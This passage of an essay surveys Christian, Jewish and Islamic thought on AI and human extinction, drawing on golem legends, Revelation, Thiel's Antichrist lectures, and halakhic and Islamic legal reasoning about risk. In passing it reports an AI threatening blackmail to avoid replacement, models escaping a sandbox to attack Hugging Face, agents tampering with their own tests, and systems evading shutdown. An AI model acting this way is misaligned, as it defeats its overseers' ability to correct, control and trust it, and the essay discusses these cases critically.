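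John Wyatt finds talk of human extinction overblown but takes catastrophic damage to computer systems seriously. He worries most about AI agents "in the hands of unscrupulous and evil-intentioned human beings". His near-term fear is close to Amodei's, but Amodei expects the possible damage to keep growing, while Wyatt appears to expect it to stop well short of extinction. He is right that losing the internet would not by itself kill everyone. Extinction would require further developments, such as systems that resist every attempt to shut them down and also control factories or weapons. But Wyatt's emphasis on evil-intentioned people fits the July attack badly, because nobody at OpenAI meant to harm Hugging Face. Others the newspaper interviewed were more doubtful than Wyatt, including the biophysicist David Watts, who called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth.

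### Babel and the human heart

David Wilkinson, the astrophysicist and minister who traced the pursuit of security outside God back to Babel, distrusts exaggerated hopes and fears about AI. He told Evangelicals Now that companies raise money by promising a utopia, while politicians and the media fear Armageddon, the last great battle in Revelation. He sees the problem as human sinfulness as much as what the technology can do. He concludes that people need to "tread carefully", which is sound advice at almost any level of risk but gives a government little help in deciding whether to halt a particular project.

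In *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE, Dan Wells traces the dangers of AI to human sin. He divides them into malevolent AI that acts against humanity, misapplied AI that does harm through carelessness, and AI that wicked people manipulate. Because people distorted by sin make and use these systems, he argues, the threat comes from "our own hearts" rather than a rogue supercomputer. Unlike many writers who call the danger exaggerated, Wells wants safeguards, because his belief in human sinfulness leads him to expect that people will readily misuse AI and that good intentions will not keep it safe.

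Two of Wells's own examples are hard to fit into this explanation. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything on Earth into paperclips, though its owner meant no harm. In a safety test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and threatened to reveal his affair, which the testers had invented. Nobody had told it to make threats. Wells could reply that sin includes vanity and haste, which lead people to build machines before they know how to control them. This would explain why companies race, but it would not solve the technical problem. Developers who weren't greedy could still train a system with the wrong goals, and safeguards against wicked users would not stop it.

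In an opinion piece in The Christian Post, Joseph Mattera objects more directly to building such machines. He argues from the Psalms that the earth belongs to God, who gave human beings stewardship of it but not sovereignty, so no company, government or scientist has the moral authority to decide whether the human race should continue to exist. Mattera also reassures readers that God sets limits to human destruction, but his point about authority applies even if the danger never comes about. An executive who continues a project despite believing it has a one in ten chance of killing everyone has made a decision that Mattera reserves for God.

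### Three views of the thousand years

Much Protestant thinking about the end of the world centers on Revelation 20. Its author, John, sees an angel bind Satan for a thousand years, while Christian martyrs come to life and reign with Christ. Satan then goes free for a last revolt, and the final judgement follows. Christians call the thousand years the millennium, and they disagree about whether Christ returns before or after it, and whether it is a literal period.

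Premillennialists believe that Christ will return before the millennium and then rule on earth, and they generally expect the world to get worse until he does. Many American evangelicals hold a version that the Anglo-Irish preacher John Nelson Darby worked out in the 1830s, in which Christ first takes believers up to heaven and the Antichrist then dominates seven years of suffering. The nineteenth-century evangelist Dwight L. Moody compared the world to a wrecked ship from which God had told him to rescue as many people as he could. A Christian who thinks like Moody would not be surprised by an AI disaster and would have little reason to work on long-term regulation instead of saving souls.

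However, premillennialism does not require passivity. Jesus says in Matthew 24 that nobody knows the day or the hour, so people still have to plan for the years before the end. Seventh-day Adventists are premillennialists, and their church grew out of a movement that expected Christ's return in 1844. Yet *God, Humanity and AI*, an article on one of the church's websites, criticizes chief executives for accepting the risks "on our behalf" as they race to build systems that can outcompete humans at every cognitive task. This objection concerns a present injustice, so it makes sense however soon Christ returns.

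Postmillennialists believe Christ will return after the millennium, a long age of faith and peace that grows as Christianity spreads. The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards held this view, and it inspired many American missionaries and social reformers in the next century. It lost most of its followers after the First World War. Postmillennialists expect improvements to institutions to last, so they have good reason to work for them and could welcome AI as a means of doing so. The same hope could also make them complacent, because a believer may conclude that no machine can prevent a future golden age that God has promised.

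Amillennialists read the thousand years as a symbol of the present period between Christ's first coming and his return, not as a separate golden age. Augustine came to this reading in the early fifth century, and most Lutheran, Anglican and Reformed churches have followed him. Amillennialists believe good and evil will grow side by side until the end, so they find in the Bible neither a promise of steady progress nor a timetable of disasters into which AI might fit. They hold that people should look after the world because God has told them to, whatever the outcome. They therefore have the least doctrinal reason to decide how dangerous AI is before looking at the evidence.

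Some Christians in all three groups reason that because Christ will return, humanity cannot die out first. Believers may also act differently from what their doctrine implies, and psychologists have measured this directly.

### AI in the Book of Revelation

Joseph Hutchinson, the Baptist pastor in South Carolina whose congregation was anxious about AI, told them that "AI wants to be God". Preachers who look for AI in Revelation usually turn to chapter 13, where John sees a beast rise from the sea and receive authority over every tribe and nation. A second beast makes people set up an image of the first, gives the image breath so that it can speak, and has anyone who refuses to worship it killed. It also makes everyone take a mark on the hand or forehead, and no one can buy or sell without it. A modern reader can easily see a chatbot in the speaking image, and digital payments or identity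 systems in the mark.

The beast in Revelation and its mark have seemed to fit so many things over the centuries that the passage gives weak support to any one of them, including AI. Many scholars think that John had the Roman Empire in mind and that the number of the beast, 666, stands for the emperor Nero. Protestant reformers in the sixteenth century saw the papacy in the beast, and American prophecy writers in the 1970s and 1980s saw the mark in barcodes and bank cards.

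Hutchinson told Higgins that the more people see others "projecting doom and despair", the more they conclude that the preacher, and the Bible, must have been right. But Christiano and Hinton base their forecasts on how AI systems behave in training and tests, and they do not predict the events of Revelation. Christiano fears that AI systems will take control of the world and keep it, whereas the beast in Revelation demands worship, rules for forty-two months and loses to Christ.

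In Revelation, John tells the faithful to endure and to refuse the mark of the beast. He does not tell them to stop the beast from rising, so a congregation that sees AI in chapter 13 might refuse to use it and do nothing to prevent others from building it. In practice, churches may be more active. Higgins describes pastors' concern about AI as a new political risk for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and quotes one person who says that churches are good at helping people argue for their vision of the common good.

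### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

The investor Peter Thiel also expects trouble from the Antichrist, but he associates that figure with people who want to restrain technology. Thiel holds no church office. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Since autumn 2025 he has lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco, Paris, Rome and Nashville. The Nashville organisers banned recording, but Politico obtained recordings of two of the lectures. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) draws on them to describe Thiel's Antichrist as a figure who halts technological progress and promotes a "one world government" of regulation.

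Thiel argues that people who fear that nuclear war, climate change or AI could destroy the world will begin to want a global authority, because no single country can control such dangers. That authority would have to watch and restrict research everywhere, and nobody living under it could escape to another country. In an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in June 2025, Thiel said that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and existential risk. Some biblical passages fit this argument. The beast of Revelation 13 has authority over every nation, and Paul warns in 1 Thessalonians that sudden destruction will come just when people are talking of peace and security.

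Thiel accepts that AI is dangerous but fears efforts to restrain it more. The theologian Ted Peters, writing in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025), notes that Thiel recognises the dangers of technology while inviting its rapid advance. In Nashville, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo of using AI's unpopularity to boost their standing, and said that Leo needed a popular cause to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals. The timing weakens that last charge, since the Vatican issued *Antiqua et Nova* more than three months before Leo became pope.

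Even without the Antichrist, Thiel's argument describes a risk that secular researchers also take seriously. A world government that could never be removed and that permanently suppressed human freedom would meet the second half of Bostrom's definition of an existential risk. But Thiel moves too quickly from regulation to world government. Governments have limited nuclear weapons by treaty since the 1960s without merging into one state, and Amodei's proposals rest on agreements between governments that would stay separate. An unregulated race could also lead to the kind of power Thiel fears. If one company or government built a superintelligence that obeyed it, its rivals might be unable to resist, and all of humanity might be unable to resist a system that obeyed nobody.

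Christian critics have concentrated on Thiel's power. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), the Italian evangelical theologian Leonardo de Chirico describes Thiel's alternative as an order based on "the law of the strongest", in which those with the most advanced technology hold the Antichrist back. The idea draws on 2 Thessalonians, where Paul writes of an unnamed force that restrains the "man of lawlessness" until the proper time. Thiel has used Paul's Greek word for this force, *katechon*. Paul never says that the restrainer is rich or technically advanced, so Thiel's candidates for the role come more from his politics than from the letter.

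Smiley (2026), who attended the Nashville lectures for Baptist News Global, turned the accusation on Thiel in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*. She lists his extreme wealth, his influence, the technology with which he helps the state watch its citizens, and his belief that he understands the forces that will save civilisation. Douthat had made a similar point to him in 2025, suggesting that an Antichrist would find Palantir's tools useful. Smiley's list is no more reliable than Thiel's for identifying the Antichrist, because many powerful people would fit it. It is stronger as a reply to his politics, since anyone who fears total control should worry about whoever builds the means of surveillance. Tuddenham reports that other critics have pointed out how closely Thiel's Antichrist resembles the people who want to regulate his businesses. This is a fair warning about his interests but, like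 Merrifield's suspicion of the AI companies, does not show that the argument is wrong.

Peters's answer does not depend on who the Antichrist is. He welcomes the efforts of technologists, churches and the United Nations to find ethical limits on AI, and says that theologians should support them. He also signed a letter that American evangelical leaders sent to President Trump in May 2025. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that they asked for the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases, but "not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate responsibly, and they looked to their own national government to ensure this. Thiel presents a choice between unrestrained progress and a world state, but the signatories asked for neither.

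## Jewish thought on made beings, human creativity and danger to life

The evangelical leaders who wrote to Trump objected to machines that nobody knows how to control. Jews have told stories about such a creature, the golem, for centuries. It is an artificial man that a learned and pious person shapes from earth and brings to life with holy names or combinations of Hebrew letters.

The oldest version is in the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and argument. In tractate Sanhedrin (65b) Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, teaches that the righteous could create a world if they wished and that only their sins prevent it. He then makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him but gets no answer. "You were created by one of our colleagues," Zeira says in the Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). "Return to your dust!" Zeira realises from the man's silence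 that he was made, and the creature has harmed nobody. In the next lines two other rabbis study a book of creation every Sabbath eve, produce a calf and eat it. None of these rabbis seems afraid of the power to make life.

Fear of the made being appears later, in a family tradition that the eighteenth-century German rabbi Jacob Emden passed on about his ancestor Elijah of Chelm. Elijah's golem kept growing until he feared that it would "destroy the world". He pulled the divine name from its forehead, but it scratched his face badly before it fell back into dust. The American rabbi Daniel Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, mentions a parallel in the Talmud, where the universe keeps expanding until God tells it "Enough!" Nevins suggests that restraining AI may be harder than creating it.

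The most famous golem belongs to Judah Loew, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Prague. The National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot* tells how Loew puts God's name in the mouth of a clay figure, which protects the city's Jews from attack. He puts it to rest before each Sabbath, but one Friday he forgets, and the golem suddenly grows and goes on a rampage until Loew tears the name out of its mouth. Loew probably had nothing to do with any golem. Leiman's *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature* describes a quarrel over a Brooklyn rabbi's claim that a 1909 book was the first to connect them. Nevins finds the connection in a work of 1847, but even that is more than two centuries after Loew's death.

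### What the golem teaches about control

*Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?*, in the Atlanta Jewish Times, treats a golem that obeys orders without common sense as a case of the alignment problem, and asks whether people could switch off an AI system as Loew switched off his golem. The comparison partly holds, because in both the Chelm and Prague stories the creature's power grows after its maker has finished, so he must act before it is too late. Elijah is hurt doing so.

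But Loew knows how to shut down his golem and can reach it. The golem has one body, and it does not hide, copy itself or predict what he will do. Christiano fears a system that foresees the shutdown and gets around it. The Prague disaster also results from forgetfulness that a more careful rabbi would have avoided, whereas even a careful developer may train a system with the wrong goals. A legend is not evidence of how likely a disaster is.

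In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, relies less on the golem than on W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener observes that magic grants what people ask for instead of what they should have asked for. He expected machines that learn to behave in the same way, and wrote that a goal-seeking machine "will not necessarily seek our goals unless we design it for that purpose". For example, a machine that plays a war game to win will pursue victory even if its own side is exterminated, unless the programmer has made survival part of the definition of victory.

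This is the problem now called misalignment. Wiener also wrote explicitly about human extermination. He thought failsafe devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understand but of little value against those nobody has recognised, and he feared that people might not recognise a danger to the whole species until it was upon them.

On 17 June 1965 Gershom Scholem, the leading historian of Jewish mysticism, spoke at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. He had persuaded its designer to call it Golem Aleph, or Golem One. Scholem joked that the old mystics had needed twenty-two letters and the engineers only two digits. He also said that the new golem, unlike the old one, seemed able to learn and improve itself, an ability he counted as an advantage but which is now the main source of worry about AI. The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn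 about AI from Jewish myth* includes his warning that a golem may have "a dangerous tendency to outgrow that control". He closed by asking the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world", which was also Elijah's fear.

### Partners in creation, and the builders of Babel

Despite such stories, the rabbis saw value in human making. In Genesis Rabbah, an early collection of commentary, Rabbi Hoshaya teaches that everything God made in the six days of creation needs more work. Wheat needs grinding, mustard needs sweetening, and even human beings need repair. In the Talmud, a judge who gives a true verdict becomes God's partner in creation, and later writers have applied the idea to medicine and technology. An engineer who hopes that AI will cure diseases can therefore see the work as a religious task.

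Partnership also has limits, because a partner is not the sole owner. In Genesis 2 God settles the first human in the garden "to work it and to tend it", a verse that the religion-and-science group Sinai and Synapses cites in discussing AI. A passage in the Mishnah, the code of about 200 CE on which the Talmud comments, bears more directly on extinction. It concerns a man who is half slave and half free, and who may therefore marry neither a slave nor a free woman. The school of Shammai objects that he will have no children, although Isaiah says God formed the earth to be inhabited, and the rabbis make his master free him. If one man's childlessness conflicts with the purpose of creation, the end of humanity would defeat that purpose altogether, a conclusion close to Riedener's.

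Rabbinic readings of Babel go beyond the usual lesson about pride. In *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a work of about the eighth century, the builders ignore a worker who falls to his death but weep when a brick falls. In Genesis Rabbah, some of the builders fear that the sky collapses every 1,656 years, as it did in Noah's flood, and want to build supports for it, although God has promised Noah that no flood will destroy the earth again. Like these builders, people who want to develop a superintelligence quickly so that it can protect humanity from other dangers may be sincere and still be pursuing a reckless project.

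Naftali Zvi Yehuda Berlin, who led the Talmudic academy in nineteenth-century Volozhin, faulted the builders of Babel for enforcing agreement. He thought they wanted to keep everyone in one place with one set of opinions and would have killed dissenters. His reading equally supports Thiel's fear of a world state and Leo's fear that a few companies will choose everyone's values. In Genesis Rabbah, though, the rabbis ask why God wiped out the generation of the flood but only scattered the builders. They answer that the builders loved one another, which gives cooperation some merit even in a bad cause.

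### A ten per cent chance of mass death

Jewish law, or halakhah, has no rules for superintelligence, but rabbis can reason from older cases. Suppose an AI developer hears from competent experts that its next model has a 10 per cent chance of killing a large part of humanity.

The best-known Jewish principle on danger to life is *pikuach nefesh*, the saving of life, which overrides every commandment except those against murder, idolatry and certain sexual offences. The Talmud's rabbis infer from a verse in Leviticus, which speaks of laws by which people shall live, that people should not die by them. The principle applies even when the danger is uncertain, so if a building collapses on the Sabbath, rescuers must dig even if they do not know whether anyone is under it, or whether that person is still alive. By this reasoning, AI developers cannot dismiss a danger just because it is unlikely.

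However, *pikuach nefesh* mainly permits people to break a rule in an emergency, and nobody breaks a rule by declining to build a model. A developer can use the principle more easily, by arguing that AI will save millions of patients. Ezekiel Landau, the chief rabbi of Prague in the later eighteenth century, considered a similar argument when colleagues asked whether doctors could perform autopsies to help future patients. He said no, because saving a life justifies breaking a prohibition only when the sick person is present. Otherwise, he reasoned, people could prepare medicines every Sabbath in case somebody fell ill.

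The duty to remove hazards fits the case better, because it applies before anyone is in danger. Deuteronomy 22:8 tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, so as not to bring bloodguilt on the house if someone falls. The Talmud's rabbis extend the verse to vicious dogs and shaky ladders, and the twelfth-century philosopher and jurist Maimonides extends it to everything that endangers life. He also requires the parapet to be at least ten handbreadths high and strong enough to hold a person who leans on it. By analogy, OpenAI's sandbox fell short of that standard when it failed in July. A developer that could not build a stronger sandbox would have to avoid the activity it was meant to make safe, just as a homeowner without a sound parapet would have to keep people off the roof.

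A serious argument on the other side comes from Jacob Ettlinger, a nineteenth-century German rabbi, who held that people may follow the odds when a danger lies only in the future, which is why they may sail the seas and cross deserts. By that reasoning, a developer with a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding disaster could proceed. But Ettlinger's travellers risk their own lives, while the developer would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. Rabbis also do not usually ignore a one-in-ten chance. Jacob of Karlin, another nineteenth-century authority, required people to inspect their food once the rate of defects reached roughly that level, and the Talmud's rabbis treat danger more strictly than forbidden food.

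Liability is the weakest protection. In Exodus, people must pay for damage caused by their ox, their pit or their fire. The owner of an ox that has gored repeatedly counts as forewarned and pays in full instead of half. A developer that had read the experts' estimate would be forewarned too. But Nevins describes several ways to escape liability. Someone who lights a safe fire is not fully liable if an unusual wind spreads it, and rabbis often excuse harm caused through a chain of indirect events. Two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, reason similarly that passengers in a self-driving car do not owe damages for accidents they could not have foreseen. Aharon Lichtenstein, a prominent Orthodox scholar who died in 2015, worried that technology would let people do terrible harm and owe nothing, and he urged the leading rabbis to close this gap in the law. Even if they did, nobody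 would survive an extinction to claim damages.

The developer might still argue that a rival would build the system anyway and put it out of business, or worse. Nevins cites a man whose ruler ordered him to kill somebody or die himself. Rava told him to accept death, asking why he thought his own blood was redder than the other man's. Imposing a risk is not murder, so the case does not settle the matter, but it shows that a threat to oneself carries little weight against the life of a bystander.

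A rabbi who believed the estimate would have strong grounds to forbid the project until the danger was far smaller. Deciding whether to believe it is harder, because experts disagree. Joseph Karo, whose sixteenth-century code most Orthodox Jews still follow, ruled that a sick person should eat on the fast of Yom Kippur if two doctors think it necessary, even if a hundred do not. By analogy, a rabbi might listen to Christiano and Hinton even if most of their colleagues disagreed. The analogy is imperfect, because missing one fast is a small loss, while giving up a useful technology could lead to deaths.

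### Rulings and essays on AI

Nevins wrote his study for the law committee of the Conservative movement, which stands between Orthodox and Reform Judaism. The committee approved it by 18 votes to 0 in June 2019. Such rulings guide Conservative rabbis, who decide for their own congregations, but Orthodox authorities do not accept them. Nevins concluded that a Jew should not normally ask a smart machine to do forbidden work on the Sabbath, and that a robot may help with a ritual but can't fulfil a commandment. Most importantly, he concluded that only humans may make life-and-death decisions. He wanted the laws of war to forbid autonomous weapons from attacking people without specific human permission.

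Nevins argued that responsibility stays with people because machines at the time could neither set independent goals nor refuse an order. He compared them to a courtyard, which the Talmud's rabbis excuse from blame for goods that somebody places in it. That comparison was fair in 2019 but fits the models that attacked Hugging Face less well, since nobody had told them to go there. His comparison with a straying animal still works, and it also leaves a human being answerable. Apart from his discussion of Elijah's golem, he comes closest to addressing extinction in a footnote on a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when an officer doubted a report of American missiles and may have prevented a nuclear war. In the New Jersey Jewish News' *Thinking about AI*, he admitted in 2023 that the new language models had surprised even people like him.

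Marcus's *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence* is an early Jewish discussion of extinction, published on a Reconstructionist site, apparently in 2023. Marcus, a computer scientist who once worked at Bell Labs and not the Gary Marcus who reported from the Vatican, strongly doubted that a successor to ChatGPT would take over the world. He argued that ChatGPT was weaker than its makers pretended and that individual computers had stopped getting much faster around 2005. The second argument has not held up, because developers have since made far more capable systems by running many chips together and improving their training methods. He also wanted mandatory evaluation of new systems by technologists and informed outsiders, because companies have a conflict of interest, and that proposal does not depend on his forecast.

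David Zvi Kalman, a scholar at the Shalom Hartman Institute, wrote the Jewish essay in the Future of Life Institute's series on religion and AI. In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, Kalman (2024) proposes that people think of AI as humanity's child, because the alternative, treating it as a god, is far more dangerous. He compares God's long trouble with human beings to a developer's trouble with a model, and writes that what developers call the alignment problem, Jews call "all of history". People kept breaking the commandments of even a perfect creator, so Kalman hopes that developers will feel real trepidation.

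The comparison is a good reason to expect failure, but God remained stronger than Adam, and AI risk is existential because a developer might not remain stronger than its model. Kalman does not discuss extinction, and he asks developers to be extremely careful without saying when they should stop. In August 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, he discussed a more practical idea, using kosher supervision as a model for certifying AI. Kosher agencies send inspectors into factories and license a symbol that shoppers trust. Amodei's outside evaluators would do similar work, but people could not opt out of an AI takeover the way shoppers can refuse uncertified food.

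In June 2026, Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* gathered opinions from rabbis and educators. Joseph Potasnik of the New York Board of Rabbis had told a meeting with Anthropic and OpenAI that the danger in the Garden of Eden was knowledge without guardrails. Mordechai Lightstone, who runs a group for Jewish technology workers, warned against making AI an idol by crediting it with a soul. Others talked about sermons, study and lost jobs. Nobody raised extinction, though they spoke before the July attack. Sara Wolkenfeld of the online library Sefaria suggested that one reason the discussion was thin is that in the Jewish world "it's not clear whose job it is to think about this".

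### Messianic hope and the calculation of the end

Wolkenfeld and the scientist Sam Arbesman also objected to the almost messianic hope that AI will bring about a utopia. They prefer *tikkun olam*, repairing the world one step at a time, and recall that Rabbi Akiva took courage from water that wore away stone drop by drop.

Traditional Jews expect the messiah to be a human king descended from David, who will gather the exiles to the land of Israel and bring peace. Many liberal Jews hope for a messianic age without a king. Maimonides taught that the world will follow its natural course even in the messianic age, and that the main change will be Israel's freedom from foreign rule. On his view, the goal of history is a better life on earth, which human extinction would make impossible. Some sages in the Talmud expected so much suffering before the messiah's arrival that one of them, Ulla, said,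 "Let him come, but let me not see him."

The Talmud's rabbis also curse people "who calculate the end" (Sanhedrin 97b), because if the date passes without the messiah, people will say that he will never come. Yet a few lines earlier Rabbi Katina says that the world will last six thousand years and then lie desolate for a thousand. The six thousand years end in 2240 by the Jewish calendar. Rabbis have not made his saying a rule of law, and it would be a poor basis for policy.

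In the seventeenth century, Jews learned that such hopes could do harm. In 1665 Nathan of Gaza proclaimed Sabbatai Zevi the messiah, and Jews across Europe and the Ottoman Empire prepared for redemption. The next year Zevi converted to Islam. An essay in The New York Review of Books on Scholem's history of the movement describes the apocalyptic mood the movement left behind as a danger that later Jewish mystics had to remove.

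The curse does not obviously cover Christiano's forecast of a takeover within three years. He is estimating the risk of an accident, as a doctor estimates a patient's chances, and rabbis rely on doctors' estimates. But the rabbis' reason for the curse does apply. If three years pass without a takeover, many people will dismiss the next warning, even though that would not prove a 50 per cent forecast wrong. Executives who announce dates for an AI utopia also risk having their next predictions dismissed.

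Expecting redemption need not make people passive. Yohanan ben Zakkai, who rebuilt Jewish learning after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70 CE, taught that someone holding a sapling when news of the messiah arrives should plant it first and then greet him. Dwight Moody's view of the world as a wrecked ship gives less reason to plant it.

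## Islamic thought on trusteeship, pride and the Last Hour

In a hadith, a report of something the Prophet said or did, Muhammad says that anyone holding a palm shoot when the Last Hour arrives should plant it if he can. Yohanan ben Zakkai gave much the same advice. The Last Hour is the end of this world, after which God raises the dead and judges them. *The Apocalyptic End of the World* describes belief in it as a fundamental article of faith. Muslims also have a large body of teaching about what people owe one another before the world ends.

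### Trustees of the earth, and the one who would not bow

In the Qur'an, which Muslims regard as God's own speech, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalīfah* on the earth (2:30). Modern Muslims usually understand the word as a steward or trustee, though many early commentators took it to mean a successor. The angels ask why he would put someone there who will spread corruption and shed blood. God does not tell them they are wrong about the bloodshed, but answers that he knows what they do not, and he teaches Adam the names of all things.

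In Qur'an 33:72, God offers the trust, or *amānah*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which are afraid and refuse to carry it. Human beings accept it, and God calls them unjust and ignorant. Commentators commonly explain the trust as moral responsibility, the duty to obey God together with the freedom to disobey. A Muslim engineer who accepts this cannot hand her duty over to a machine, because she will answer for it herself. The verse's criticism also suits a company that trains an AI system it does not know how to control, because the company has taken on a responsibility without understanding how great it is.

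*Tawḥīd*, the oneness of God, is the central doctrine of Islam. God has no partner or equal and created everything else, so people may worship only him and hold their authority over the earth in trust.

Iblis, the Satan of the Qur'an, is the great example of pride. When God commands the angels to bow to Adam, Iblis, who is with them, refuses. "I am better than him," he says (38:76), because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. He falls through pride rather than a lack of intelligence, since he knows that God exists and understands the order. He asks God to let him live until the resurrection so that he can lead people astray, and God agrees.

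### Iblis and the race for superintelligence

Canadian Muslim Journal based its editorial of 29 November 2026 on this story. The editors propose that AI could become "angelic" or "satanic", by which they mean directions the technology could take, not spirits inside computers. Angels in the Qur'an have immense power but no arrogance, and do as God commands (16:49–50). AI is angelic, in this sense, when it serves people humbly.

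The editors find three dangers on the satanic path. First, people may turn a tool into a god, which *tawḥīd* forbids. The promise that technology will defeat death reminds them of Satan's offer to Adam of a Tree of Immortality (20:120). Second, people may come to feel obsolete. Ranking human beings by computing speed repeats the mistake of Iblis, because human dignity comes from moral responsibility, consciousness and the spirit that God breathed into Adam. Third, people overstep every limit once they think themselves self-sufficient (96:6–7). The editors compare this with the AI agents that tampered with their own tests in the summer of 2026 to raise their scores.

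The story of Iblis is a good answer to the common argument that a machine much cleverer than people would also be wise enough to treat them well. Iblis knows more about God than Adam does, yet he sets out to ruin Adam. Hinton makes the same point without the theology when he says that "being intelligent and wanting what we want are two very different things." Muslims who have known the story since childhood should find that easy to believe.

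Pride is less useful for explaining what the agents did. An agent that alters its score is doing what its training rewarded, and it need not think itself better than anyone. The accusation of pride better fits the people who build such systems. The comparison with angels is also limited, because angels obey God, who is just, while an AI system would obey whoever owns it, so even a perfectly humble one could serve a tyrant.

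The editors' recommendations partly fill that gap. They support Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, in calling for global limits on superintelligence. They also want independent safety audits and a say in the decisions for people outside Silicon Valley, including faith communities. They justify this religiously by saying that each person answers for his or her own deeds. They advise readers against both panic and indifference.

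### How jurists weigh a new danger

No verse or hadith mentions AI, so Muslim jurists reason from the purposes of the law. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) set out this method in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation. Classical scholars identified five things the law exists to preserve: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Human extinction would end all five, since nobody would be left to believe, think, have children or own anything.

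Jurists also use legal maxims, such as "no harm and no reciprocating harm", which comes from a hadith, and the rule that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits. The usual model for the second is the Qur'anic verse on wine and gambling, in which God says that they have some benefit but that their sin is greater (2:219). The same reasoning can justify postponing a good project. Muhammad decided against rebuilding the Kaaba, the shrine in Mecca, on its original foundations, although that would have been religiously preferable, because it might have shaken the faith of new converts.

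Another tool is *sadd al-dharāʾiʿ*, blocking the means to harm, by which a jurist may forbid something harmless in itself because of what it leads to. The likelihood of the harm matters a great deal. Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Egyptian jurist, gave examples at both extremes. Everyone agrees that people may not dig wells in a public road or poison food, and that they may grow grapes, although somebody will make wine from a few of them. Jurists dispute the cases in between.

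Suppose a company wants to train a system that competent experts give a one per cent chance of escaping control and killing nearly everyone. Judged by likelihood alone, the company's case resembles the grape grower's. The company could also cite the maxim that doubt does not remove certainty, and argue that nobody should give up a lawful activity because of speculation.

But the worst the grape grower risks is some drunkenness, which a community survives. AbuTaleb and colleagues say that jurists setting priorities should consider, among other things, how many people a harm affects, how severe it is and how certain it is. In this case, the number and severity could hardly be greater but the certainty is low, and they do not explain how to weigh these factors against each other. The company's argument has a similar weakness, however, because the extra good its next model would do is also a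 forecast.

The eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali, whom scholars usually credit with the list of five purposes, discussed when a community may sacrifice innocent people. In his example, an army advances behind a shield of Muslim captives, and if the defenders do not shoot, the enemy will conquer them and kill everyone, including the captives. Al-Ghazali allowed the defenders to shoot only if it was necessary and the danger was certain and threatened the whole community. He did not allow the passengers of a sinking boat to throw one man overboard, because they are not the whole community.

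A company that would risk everyone's life to cure diseases fails his last two tests, because the cures are not certain and the patients, however many, are not all of humanity. A company that says a rival is about to build something deadly has a better argument, since that danger could threaten all of humanity. But it would still have to show that the danger was certain and that its own system would prevent it, which it could hardly do while experts disagree about both.

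If jurists found the project too dangerous, they could justify government action to stop it. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of one of the four Sunni schools of law, generally refused to let judges restrict how a free adult ran his own affairs. He made exceptions for an ignorant doctor, a reckless giver of legal opinions and a bankrupt transport contractor, because they endangered the public. Later jurists drew on such cases for the rule that an individual must bear a private loss to prevent a public one.

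AbuTaleb and colleagues take as their main example whether AI may issue fatwas, and conclude that it may not do so on its own. Where harm is credible and far-reaching, they write, "restraint is a necessity and outweighs any speculative benefit", and they extend this to every use of AI. They do not discuss extinction, but if mistaken religious advice is enough to justify a prohibition, a credible danger to all human life must be more than enough. The difficulty is that jurists would have to ask engineers whether the danger is credible.

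The paper holds firmly that an AI system cannot be liable, since it has no will or moral agency. It also rejects a comparison between AI and a trained dog, because developers can constrain their systems with safeguards and human approval. The paper generally attributes harm to companies that release immature systems for speed or profit, not to any inherent inability to control them. It appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox. If developers cannot reliably constrain the strongest systems, the paper's own condemnation of knowingly exposing people to foreseeable harm becomes a reason not to build them yet.

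### Permission, and the option to refuse

Engels, in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, finds no unified Islamic doctrine on AI. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists within the 57-state Organization of Islamic Cooperation, comes closest to speaking for many countries. It took up AI at its May 2025 session in Doha and issued *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

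The jurists ruled that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions. Its purpose, funding and outcomes must be lawful. It must bring benefit and prevent harm. It must not insult religions. It must protect information and people's rights and freedoms. It must not threaten "individual, societal, or national security". People must use it honestly, with proper documentation and transparency. The default follows jurists' usual presumption that worldly things are lawful until someone gives a reason to forbid them.

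The council did not mention superintelligence, loss of control or extinction. Its condition about security would cover all three, and because the ruling applies to development as well as use, it reaches unreleased models more clearly than Leo XIV's call for slower adoption does. But the jurists did not say how likely a threat must be to violate the condition, or who should decide, so a company could say that its system threatens nobody unless something goes wrong. They took no position on legal personality for AI, which Leo later rejected, but recommended studying it. They had also reviewed a charter on AI for Muslim countries, which 53 states had approved two months earlier, according to ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

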